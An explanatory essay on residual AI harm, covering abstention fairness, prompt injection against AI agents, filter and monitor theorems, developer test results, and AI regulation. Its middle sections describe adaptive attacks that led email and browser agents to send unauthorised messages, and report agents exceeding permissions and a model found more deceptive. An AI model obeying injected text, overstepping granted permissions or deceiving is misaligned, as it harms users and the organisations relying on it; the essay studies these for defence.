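Accuracy can fall when a model declines the cases in which it is least confident, because models are sometimes most confident when they are wrong. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It can then be confidently wrong about patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to need a diagnosis. Suppose a model diagnoses 40 of 100 such patients correctly. It declines the 50 cases in which it is least confident, 25 of which it would have diagnosed correctly. It diagnoses only 15 of the remaining 50 correctly,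 so its accuracy falls from 40% to 30%.

Jones and colleagues prove that, if a model's confidence follows certain common symmetrical patterns, declining more cases raises accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and lowers it for one that starts below. They therefore tried training models to do as well as possible on the worst-off group before letting them decline cases. Declining cases then improved both average accuracy and accuracy for the worst-off group. The method requires a group label for each training example, and organisations often don't have those labels.

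Capping every group's error rate doesn't guarantee equal service. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) presents a method for setting such caps and warns that a group with harder questions will receive fewer answers. With a 10% cap, for example, a system might answer 900 of 1,000 questions from one group and 400 of 1,000 from another. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) adds that declining low-confidence cases disproportionately affects small subgroups, and that researchers usually check fairness only for broad groups.

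A group whose cases the system often declines isn't necessarily worse off. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes abstention as creating two tracks, one where people decide with AI help and one where they decide without it. If the unaided cases go to a careful specialist, the group may be better off. If they go onto a six-month waiting list, the group loses out even though the system never gives it a wrong answer. As with risk scores, the fairness theorem still applies to the two tracks combined.

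### What to measure before relying on abstention

An organisation can start by running the system on its own cases without showing anyone the results. It should record the answers the system would have withheld as well as those it would have given. Otherwise it can't tell whether the system is withholding mostly wrong answers or mostly correct ones that people could have used.

The deploying organization also needs to know how often its staff are wrong on the declined cases, at their normal workload and when they know that the system has declined. To find out whether that knowledge changes their decisions, it could attach a notice to a randomly chosen half of the declined cases. It would need roughly 780 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 38% and 45%. A small office may never see that many, and would have to rely on studies of similar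 work or leave a wide margin for error.

For each group of people it serves, the organisation should record how many cases the system declines, how accurate its answers are, and what finally happens to everyone, including the people whose cases it declined. If the system rarely answers cases from one group, that group benefits little from answers that are as accurate as those given to other groups.

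Finally, the organisation has to count the people whose declined cases nobody takes up, and assign a penalty for leaving them without help. This penalty is d in Chow's rule, and omitting it in effect sets it to zero. The best policy under the rule would then be to decline every case with any chance of error, which would make the system look harmless however many people it failed to help.

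## What changes when attackers look for the failures

Studies of abstention measure error rates on questions and patients that were not chosen to fool the system. An AI agent that reads email or web pages also processes text from people who want it to fail. They can search for the inputs it handles worst, so its average failure rate may be a poor measure of the harm they could do.

### Why a low failure rate is weak comfort

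An attacker can send 500 malicious emails at almost no cost. If each attack independently succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 63% for 100 attacks and over 99% for 500.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It is too pessimistic when some targets resist every attack. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card (the developer's account of its tests) for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would exceed 99% after 25 attempts. It was only 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so a model that is easy to attack in one job can be safe in another.

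The formula is too optimistic when attackers learn about their target. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 whose user had asked it only to read and summarise. Misleading emails from a fixed set got it to send a message in 0.67% of cases. The researchers then used the same model as the attacker, showed it the assistant's instructions and let it write up to 45 emails for each of 150 scenarios, with feedback after each failure. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios. At the original rate, at least one of 45 independent attempts would have succeeded only about 26% of the time. The attacking model's first email worked in 61.4% of cases, so most of the gain came before any trial and error.

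Attackers can also reuse what works. The best emails written against that assistant succeeded without changes 92.6% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 63.3% on GPT-5.4. If a system mishandles one ordinary email in a million, an office that receives 1,000 emails a day would expect a failure about once every three years. But an attacker who finds such an email can send it in one afternoon to every office that uses the system.

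### Early theorems about image classifiers

Before AI agents were common, researchers were asking whether such weaknesses are unavoidable. They had found that someone could make an image classifier mislabel a picture with changes too small for a person to notice.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and hard to fool. One clue, which an attacker can't reverse, gives the right label, say, 95% of the time. Many weak clues together almost always give the right label, but an attacker can reverse them with tiny changes. A classifier that uses only the first clue is right 95% of the time, with or without an attacker. Any classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary examples is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

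Ali Shafahi and colleagues' *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2019) used geometry instead. In a space with very many dimensions, nearly all of a large region lies close to its edge. So if the images in a class are spread widely enough, the classifier will mislabel most of them, either as they are or after some small change.

Both results depend on how the data is distributed. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that real images may be concentrated enough to escape their bound. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* (2020), Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images in four standard datasets. Images with different labels were further apart than the changes that researchers usually allow an attacker to make. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images must therefore exist, although training isn't guaranteed to find it. The early theorems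 were correct, but they didn't establish a harm floor for these datasets.

### When two requests look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof about AI agents doesn't depend on how data is distributed. Suppose an agent receives an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. In one case the approval is real, and in the other a fraudster has written exactly the same email. Everything else the agent can see is identical in both cases, including its memory and the results of any checks.

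The agent then has the same probability p of paying in both cases. Its chance of carrying out the attack is p, and its chance of blocking the honest request is 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more. An agent that always pays, or never does, is certain to be wrong in one of the two cases. A much more intelligent agent, or a human clerk, would face the same limit with the same information.

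The proof doesn't show that every deployment contains such a pair of cases. If the agent can check a digital signature or ask the department head, the two cases no longer look the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that a fully autonomous agent will always face the trade-off, because attackers can keep inventing new situations and each check covers only some of them. This is plausible for an agent that deals with strangers on any subject, but much less so for one that only pays invoices matching a signed purchase order.

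Many failures in their experiments were also avoidable. In 100 scenarios with no attacker, a colleague's email combined a request the agent was allowed to carry out with one it wasn't, such as confirming a deal with an outside supplier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the unauthorised message 6% of the time, GPT-5.4 34%, and GPT-5.2 65%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the others' to zero.

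Agents also carried out a smaller share of requests that went beyond their permission when they had first handled some legitimate requests from the same sender. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 29.9% to 7.0%, while GPT-5.4's fell less, from 36.2% to 24.5%.

Some safety training increased the failures it was meant to prevent. SecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama model that researchers trained to resist prompt injection. When an email falsely claimed that the user had given permission, SecAlign sent an unauthorised reply 88.2% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the original model. When asked to look for attacks, it flagged 54.6% of them, compared with 89.8% for the original. An organisation can't use the theorem to excuse failures that clearer instructions or a different model would prevent.

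### When acting is worth the risk

For requests that really do look identical, the organisation has to choose p. Suppose 1 in 1,000 is hostile. Acting on an honest request gains 1 unit, acting on a hostile one loses 5,000, and refusing gains nothing. The average result of acting is

0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 5,000 = −4.001

so the agent should refuse them all. Acting on a random half would only halve the average loss. The break-even loss is 0.999/0.001, or 999 units. If a hostile request costs less than that, acting is better.

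Refusal can also hurt people. If each honest person the agent refuses loses 10 units, refusing everyone causes an average loss of 9.99 units per request, which is worse than acting. The break-even loss then rises to 10,989. An agent that arranges urgent medical transport should therefore accept more risk than one that books restaurants, if a successful attack would do equal damage in either case.

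Attackers also respond to the organisation's choice, so deploying an agent can raise the rate of attack. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system doesn't have this problem, because the purchase doesn't make illness more common. Suppose the organisation finds before launch that only 1 in 10,000 requests is hostile. Acting on requests then gains an average of about 0.5 units per request, even with a loss of 5,000 for each hostile one. But an agent that acts on these requests makes attacks more profitable, and the gain disappears if the hostile share doubles.

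The agent could improve the result by obtaining more information. Suppose it asks the user to confirm every request, which uses 0.1 units of the user's time. If the user spots every hostile request, the average gain is 0.899 units. If the user spots 90%, it is 0.399. Below about 82%, refusing everything is better again. Users may find it hard to stay above that level, because someone who sees 999 honest requests for each hostile one could easily start approving them without reading.

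The organisation can also limit the loss. If the agent can pay out at most 500 units per request, acting gains about 0.5 units on average. But ten hostile requests for 500 units each do as much damage as one for 5,000, so the limit should cover the total paid in a day as well as each payment.

### What the Defense Trilemma assumes

Many organisations try to filter out hostile text before the model reads it. As a simple example of Bhatt and colleagues' theorem about such filters, suppose each prompt has a danger score between 0 and 1, and only scores below 0.5 are safe. A filter that preserves safe prompts must leave those at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If it must also treat similar prompts similarly, it has to leave the unsafe prompt at 0.5 unchanged too. The filter could replace everything from 0.5 upwards with a harmless prompt, but it would then treat prompts at 0.4999 and 0.5 completely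 differently.

The theorem needs all of these assumptions, and a defence that breaks any one of them escapes it:

| Assumption | What escapes it |
|---|---|
| The only defence is a filter that rewrites prompts before the model reads them | Safety training, changes to the model's design, checks on its output, human review |
| The filter treats similar prompts similarly | A blocklist, or a classifier that rejects some prompts outright |
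| Safe prompts pass through unchanged, or at least keep the same danger score | A filter that gives up some usefulness |
| Tiny steps can lead from any prompt to any other, and the danger score has no sudden jumps | A fixed menu of separate requests |
| Some prompts are safe and some are unsafe | A model that never exceeds the danger threshold |

Real text is made of separate characters, so it meets the fourth assumption only approximately. Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for a finite set of prompts, in which a filter that makes every prompt safe and leaves safe prompts unchanged must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly a defect, since the filter is meant to replace attacks with something harmless. But the model's input then no longer shows that an attack took place, so any logging has to happen before the filter.

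The guaranteed failure may also be harmless, because it lies exactly on the threshold and the model's response there could be a polite refusal. Proving that clearly unsafe prompts get through requires a further condition, G > ℓ(K + 1), where G is how steeply danger rises at the threshold, K is the most the filter can stretch the distance between two prompts, and ℓ is the most the danger score changes per unit of distance the filter moves a prompt.

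The researchers tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, by sorting prompts into a grid and scoring 82 of its cells. A smooth filter left 68 cells unsafe, including all three that the theorem predicted. The researchers designed that filter to move prompts almost sideways instead of towards safety, so this result doesn't show how well a good filter would do. Another filter, which could treat neighbouring cells differently and move a prompt up to eight steps, left no unsafe cells. However, it was given every cell's score, which a real filter would have to estimate.

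The theorem does not apply to a filter that rejects prompts outright, but such a filter still has to identify the hostile ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's filters on 8,400 emails, half of which made false claims about permission. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the filters scored 0.43 and 0.59. They received only the emails, not what the user had allowed, so they lacked the information needed to do much better.

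### Agents that lose their tools

An organisation doesn't have to recognise hostile text if it limits what an agent can do after reading any untrusted text. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved in November that this can work. The machine-checked proof covers agents that fix a plan from the user's request before reading anything untrusted. A separate program, the monitor, allows or denies each use of a tool. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that hidden instructions could make the agent use.

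To define security, Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if attackers can use it to tell two possible secrets apart only when they could also do so using the imaginary one. For example, suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who tricks the agent into sending the calendar has gained nothing, because an ordinary request would have worked. But if the agent also holds a password reset code and an attacker gets it, the agent is not relatively secure.

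The result is consistent with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof. Once an agent has lost a tool, it can't use that tool for either honest or hostile requests, so the only errors are on honest requests. An agent that loses the ability to send email can still summarise an inbox, but it can't reply to anyone. Dongol points out that a monitor that denied every action would also count as secure, so an organisation has to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

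The order of events matters too. If the agent reads an untrusted email first and loses its tools a step later, an attacker may be able to exploit the delay. Waiting to look up new secrets until the tools are gone isn't enough, because the agent's memory may already contain private data.

Some agents need to keep a tool, and user approval can make this safer. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves the agent's next message without specifying its wording, and an attacker can get the agent to send private data. If the user approves the exact words, the attacker sees only the approved message. Even then, someone who can measure when the message arrives may learn a little about the private data.

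The theorem has several other conditions. Each hidden instruction can trigger only one action, and the moment when the model obeys can't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers. The agent must be able to reach its tools only through the monitor, and attackers must not be able to see which actions the monitor denies. The theorem covers only leaks, so it excludes other attacks, such as one that deletes files without revealing anything. It also doesn't apply to agents in which the model chooses every action, such as a browser agent that decides where to click by looking at the page.

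Relative security can also permit a much larger leak than people might expect. Suppose an agent is meant to tell anyone whether their guess at a six-digit code is correct. A wrong guess rules out only one of the million possible codes. If an attacker makes the agent reveal the whole code, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two codes, some guess would have distinguished them. Dongol gives a similar example as a warning. An organisation that relies on limiting the number of guesses would need a stricter definition of security.

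### What developers report

Developers' own figures have improved quickly. The notes *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarise Anthropic's tests from April 2026, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports results from its July system card. For agents that use a web browser, attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Model | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
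|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.68% (1 of 148) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% of 129 scenarios (safeguards not stated) | |

The first two rows come from the same comparison, but Opus 5 was tested on a different number of scenarios. The rate fell from 80% to under 1% between two models released about two months apart, which shows that most of the earlier failures were not part of any harm floor.

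With zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If attempts were independent, the Opus 5 rate would rise to about 49% within 500 attempts. The Opus 4.6 results suggest the real increase would be smaller, because some targets resist repeated attacks.

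OpenAI reports improvements too. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* says the company's tests of GPT-5.6 showed better resistance to direct prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model instead of hiding text in something it reads. The article still recommends that a person approve every payment, data export and destructive operation. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that newer model as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

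An organisation can't assume that an update makes its agent safer. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that the card mentioned this without emphasis, beneath a reassuring headline. It found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

These tests also cover only the attacks that developers and their contractors try. Dongol cites research in which attackers who adapted to their target got past twelve recent defences. A low score is good evidence that known attacks have become harder, but weak evidence about what an attacker could do with months to study one valuable target.

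### Two responses to the same limit

In December 2025, two institutions concluded that prompt injection may never go away, but they gave different advice about it. One was the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's adviser on computer security. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, sets out the view of one of the NCSC's technical directors.

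SQL injection is an older attack on databases, in which someone enters text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this by marking the text as data, so the database never runs it. A language model doesn't separate data from commands, because it processes everything in its prompt as text to continue. David C therefore expects that developers can reduce prompt injection but may never eliminate it. He concludes that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

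For other systems, the NCSC post recommends limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. While a model processes text from someone, it should have no more access than that person has. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have almost no access to its user's files. The post also recommends recording failed attempts to use tools, which may reveal an attacker who is still experimenting, and warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection completely.

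Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams aimed at people. OpenAI still offered the Atlas browser's agent, which can click and type for the user. It had trained a model to attack the agent, and in one test that model got the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the new attacks and gave the updated version to all Atlas users.

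OpenAI had also designed the agent to ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as making a purchase or sending an email. The company advised users to read those requests carefully, give narrow instructions, and keep the agent logged out of websites when it didn't need their accounts. Staying logged out is close to what the NCSC post recommends, but OpenAI left that choice to users.

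David C reasons from how current language models work, and OpenAI from experience with scams, so neither statement is a theorem. Someone might yet design a model that keeps instructions and data apart. But the refund email could still fool such a model, because the false claim of approval is information the agent needs for its task, not an instruction. Only a check outside the email can show whether the claim is true.

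The two positions are also compatible. The NCSC post allows for systems that can tolerate some successful attacks, and OpenAI could argue that its browser agent is one of them. Whether it is depends on what the agent can access. If it compares hotel prices while logged out, a successful attack might waste an hour. If it is logged in to a company's bank account, the loss could be far above the break-even point. A confirmation request protects the company only if an employee reads it properly.

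Analysts at the research firm Gartner went further than either institution and warned companies to ban AI browsers, ITPro reports. A ban causes little difficulty for employees who can easily browse for themselves, but more for one who can't use a keyboard and relies on the agent to fill in forms. A company could meet that employee's need by allowing the agent only on the few websites the job requires.

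## Who may accept the harm that remains

A company that gives an AI agent access to its own bank account mainly risks its own money, but a court that uses a risk score or a city that screens welfare applicants puts other people at risk. The three views on deployment disagree about whether an organisation may accept a harm that it won't suffer. Someone who wants the best possible system can argue that reducing total harm gives the organisation enough authority to do so. Opponents reply that the people who might be harmed never agreed to this. A narrower deployment can sometimes avoid the dispute by covering only people who sign up, as Utah's acne pilot does, but defendants don't choose to be in court.

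### Accepted and acceptable

Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, distinguishes whether a technology is socially accepted from whether it is ethically acceptable. It is socially accepted if a community accepts or merely tolerates it, which researchers can find out with a survey. Whether it is ethically acceptable depends on moral questions, such as who bears the risk and whether they had a fair say.

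One of Taebi's examples shows that a project can have local support without the informed agreement of the people who would live beside it. A company in Louisiana asked local communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility", and they did. The company hadn't told them that the plant would enrich uranium, and it never gave them an estimate of the risks. It also consulted communities some distance away instead of those closest to the proposed sites. A city could make the same mistake with a welfare model by asking residents in general about "smarter checks" without specifically consulting the people it would investigate.

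A lack of protest is even weaker evidence. The review *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* points out that people may put up with a risk without endorsing it. Few defendants challenge their risk scores, but most lack the money or information to do so.

Experts can't settle what is acceptable on their own. Taebi gives three reasons for asking the people affected: they have a moral right to know about a risk and to consent to it, a democracy should take account of different values, and local people often know things that experts don't. He recommends wide reflective equilibrium, a method from the philosopher John Rawls in which people revise their judgements about particular cases, their general principles and their moral theories until all three fit together. This is a good way to find objections that a survey would miss. It may not produce a decision, because people who start with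 different values can each reach a consistent position and still disagree.

### Consent and compensation

In medicine, a patient can refuse a treatment. Taebi cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's objection that the same rule for a shared risk would give every affected person a veto. Suppose a system affects 10,000 people, each of whom independently has a 99.9% chance of agreeing to it. The chance that they all agree is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The existing process wouldn't get everyone's consent either, so requiring it would rule out both using the system and not using it.

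Somebody therefore has to decide for other people, and needs a legitimate basis for doing so. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness, argues that the more power an organisation has over people, the more it needs to justify how it uses that power. A government often has a monopoly, so the people it turns down can't go elsewhere. The chapter adds that employers and lenders still need good reasons for important decisions, even when people can try another one.

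A fall in total harm is one such reason, but the total doesn't show who gains and who loses. In the earlier office example, the present process wrongly harms 300 people a year and the best possible system harms 200. Suppose only 50 people would be harmed by both. The new system then spares 250 people and harms 150 who would have been safe under the present process. Those 150 are harmed so that others can be spared, even though no possible system would do less total harm.

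Compensation can make this fairer. The office usually can't tell which of the 200 would have been safe before, so it would have to compensate them all. If each wrongful harm costs £1,000 to put right, the total is £200,000 a year, or £20 for each of its 10,000 cases. The United States does something similar for vaccines. It taxes each dose 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents, and the money funds compensation for people with recognised vaccine injuries, who don't have to prove fault.

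Money is less suitable when it buys agreement in advance. Taebi accepts compensation for a community that takes on extra risk while others get the benefit, but he cites a warning that developers can use it to "bribe" communities. His main example is a shared site for several countries' nuclear waste, which might protect future generations better than many separate sites. But if acceptance were the only test, rich countries could regularly send their waste to poor ones that need the money. A company that paid a poor district to test an unproven medical AI would raise the same problem, even if every resident signed a consent form.

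### How existing rules handle harm that can't be removed

Legislators, regulators and courts have dealt with unavoidable harm for a long time. Their rules differ both in which of the three comparisons they use (with the baseline, with the benefit of the task, or with a fixed limit) and in who makes the judgement:

| Rule | Main comparison | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9(5) | None specified | The system's provider |
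| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Fixed limit | EU legislators |
| US NIST framework | A limit each organisation sets for itself | The organisation |
| British health and safety law | Fixed limit, plus a test of whether further precautions are worth their cost | The employer, then the regulator and courts |
| US product liability, comment k | Baseline and benefit | A court, after an injury |
| US product liability, comment e | Benefit | A court, after an injury |

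### The European Union

The AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and welfare. The current text of *Article 9*, as given by the European Commission, requires the provider (usually the company that develops the system) to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for those it can't eliminate. The risk that remains must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

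The Act therefore requires a system both to reach the harm floor and to be acceptable, so a provider can't pass just by proving that no better design exists. But Article 9 doesn't say what makes a risk acceptable, and van Lier and colleagues note that the Act doesn't fully settle the principles for judging this. The provider could judge the risk against the baseline, the benefit or a limit of its own, and for most high-risk uses outside regulated products it also checks its own compliance.

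Article 9(3) makes the position of a provably unavoidable harm less clear, because it covers only risks that someone can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information. Read literally, it might exclude a harm that no design can reduce. It is probably better read as covering any risk the provider can reduce, since Article 9(5) mentions risks that can't be eliminated. Most of the harms in this debate would then be covered, because designers can usually reduce them, even if not to zero.

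No court has had to decide this, because the rules aren't in force yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the dates:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 |
| Bans added in 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

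The EU postponed the last two dates partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on how providers manage quality.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some uses outright. AI Law Wiki's *News EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* lists harmful manipulation, social scoring and live biometric identification by police in public places among the original eight bans, although the biometric ban has exceptions. Article 5 also bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. This comes close to Harcourt's position, since a more accurate profile would be just as illegal. But the ban is narrower, because it doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime.

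These bans are mostly fixed limits, because a provider can't escape them by showing that its system does less harm than people do. The two added in July 2026, which cover AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, depend partly on safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits providers from selling systems intended to produce such material. It also prohibits them from selling a general image generator that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result.

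Legislators have accepted that a generator with good safeguards may occasionally produce a terrible image. This makes sense if no filter can be perfect, since the alternative would be to ban most image generators. Under the regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Without the second condition, the best available generator would pass however often it failed. But the regulation doesn't quantify "sufficiently", so a provider must first decide what is sufficient and may later have to defend that decision to a regulator.

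### The American risk framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. NIST says that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some failures will always happen and an organisation may waste resources on the wrong ones. It asks organisations to document the residual risk and tell users about it.

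The framework doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. Each organisation sets its own "risk tolerance", influenced by laws, industry norms and the communities affected. The framework recommends comparing an AI system with human performance and considering alternatives that don't use AI, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give the results.

NIST is firmer about when to stop. It says an organisation should safely halt development and deployment if serious harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, until it can manage the risks sufficiently. If the lowest achievable level of harm exceeds the organisation's tolerance, it can meet that condition only by changing the task or raising its tolerance. Nothing in this voluntary framework prevents it from raising its tolerance.

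### Britain's two tests

British law requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safety engineers usually phrase this as making risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The classic explanation comes from a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal said the mine's owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it, and could leave out a precaution only if these were grossly disproportionate to the risk.

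Suppose a warehouse uses robots, and an extra sensor would prevent an average of one death every 100 years. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the sensor is worth £20,000 a year. If it cost £30,000 a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but ALARP would probably still require it because the cost isn't grossly out of proportion to the benefit. If it cost £1 million a year, the company could leave it out.

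At the harm floor, no change to the system would reduce the risk, so ALARP requires no further design changes. It could still require a precaution outside the system, such as a person who checks its decisions. HSE also gives guideline figures for the highest tolerable yearly chance of death. Above that limit, the activity normally has to stop even if the employer has done everything practicable. HSE regards risks below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Risks between these levels are only "tolerable", meaning society is willing to live with them for the sake of the benefits, provided somebody keeps them under control.

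This system defines who may accept the remaining harm better than the EU's Article 9 does. The employer makes the first judgement, but the regulator publishes the limits, and in court the employer has to prove that it wasn't reasonably practicable to do more. The system is weaker for AI because its limits concern death. They don't cover how many people a city may wrongly investigate or how many a lender may wrongly refuse.

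### American product liability

American courts usually consider unavoidable harm after somebody has been injured. They often consult the Restatements, which are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and academics. A Restatement doesn't bind a court unless the court adopts it.

Comment k to section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965) covers "unavoidably unsafe" products. Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which fairly often had very serious side effects. Under the comment, selling the vaccine is fully justified because untreated rabies kills. A maker that prepares such a product properly and gives a proper warning isn't strictly liable for it.

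The baseline argument is most persuasive here, because the patient would die without the vaccine and the person who bears the risk also gets the benefit. The patient can also read the warning and refuse. A defendant with a wrong risk score has none of these protections. The score may keep the defendant in jail to make other people safer, and a warning would not help. Comment k is therefore a good precedent for a diagnostic system that patients choose, but a poor one for a court's risk tool.

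Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), a product's design is generally defective if a reasonable alternative would have made it safer, much as a less discriminatory alternative can defeat a lender's defence. A product that already does as little harm as any design could would normally pass this test. But comment e to section 2 describes an exception, suggested by some courts, under which the maker of a very dangerous product with very little use may be liable even if no better design was possible. The comment's example is an exploding cigar that sets a man's beard on fire. A cigar that didn't explode would be safer but wouldn't work as a prank, and the comment concludes that the maker shouldn't have sold the cigar at all.

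Under comment e, a court weighs the harm against the benefit of having the product at all, a comparison the best-possible-system argument tends to leave out. The exception is narrow. According to comment d, courts have generally not used such reasoning against whole categories of widely used products, such as alcohol and firearms, because legislatures and agencies are better placed to decide whether people may sell them. On that view, a judge could find that one worthless and dangerous chatbot should never have gone on sale, but elected politicians would decide whether courts may use risk scores.

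The law is also unsettled on when AI counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead, but only for defects in the app, not for ideas expressed in it.

### Developers that decide for themselves

Companies that develop the most capable AI models currently make many of these decisions internally. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it was also more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released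 a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI has since described a stricter process in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. It is also working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be difficult, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

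People inside the company set the safety standard and decide whether a model meets it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of its board oversees the process. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives an example. On September 1 the company announced that Astra was its first model to reach its own "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then used its own framework to determine which extra safeguards the model needed, and most of the people whose systems it might attack had no part in the decision.

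OpenAI gave something up by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, so the decision is evidence that a developer can turn down its own product. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI set the right standard for release. Outsiders see which models fail, but not how close the released models came to failing or whether OpenAI met the same standard two months later.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision but said such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable rules. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, London, found it strange that people were debating the decision at all, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

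The comparison with brakes is persuasive if the fault can be fixed. But all brakes fail at some rate, and people buy cars because regulators and long experience have established that the rate is low enough. Nobody outside OpenAI has comparable figures for this model, and Baronchelli himself says the published information doesn't show how likely it was to cause harm.

### Recording what the decision-maker doesn't understand

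A safety case can also be convincing without anyone understanding it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that people now write and review safety cases under time pressure, and that AI tools can produce coherent ones that no human has thought through. They propose that whoever approves a system should sign a statement that they understand enough to make the decision, and back it with evidence.

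Part of the statement is a list of what the person doesn't understand. For each item they record how well they grasp it and whether the decision depends on it. Suppose a manager is about to approve an agent that pays invoices:

| Item | Does the manager understand it? | Does the decision depend on it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the language model works internally | Hardly | No, a separate program limits payments to £500 a day | Record it and carry on |
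| Whether the £500 limit includes refunds | No | Yes | Find out before approving |
| How often the agent obeys hidden instructions | Only from the supplier's report | Yes, if the limit excludes refunds | Justify relying on the report, or don't approve |

This is more useful than a general promise to understand the system, because it separates harmless ignorance from ignorance that should delay approval. It is also fair to non-experts, because a manager can rely on someone else's understanding as long as they say so and explain why that person deserves trust.

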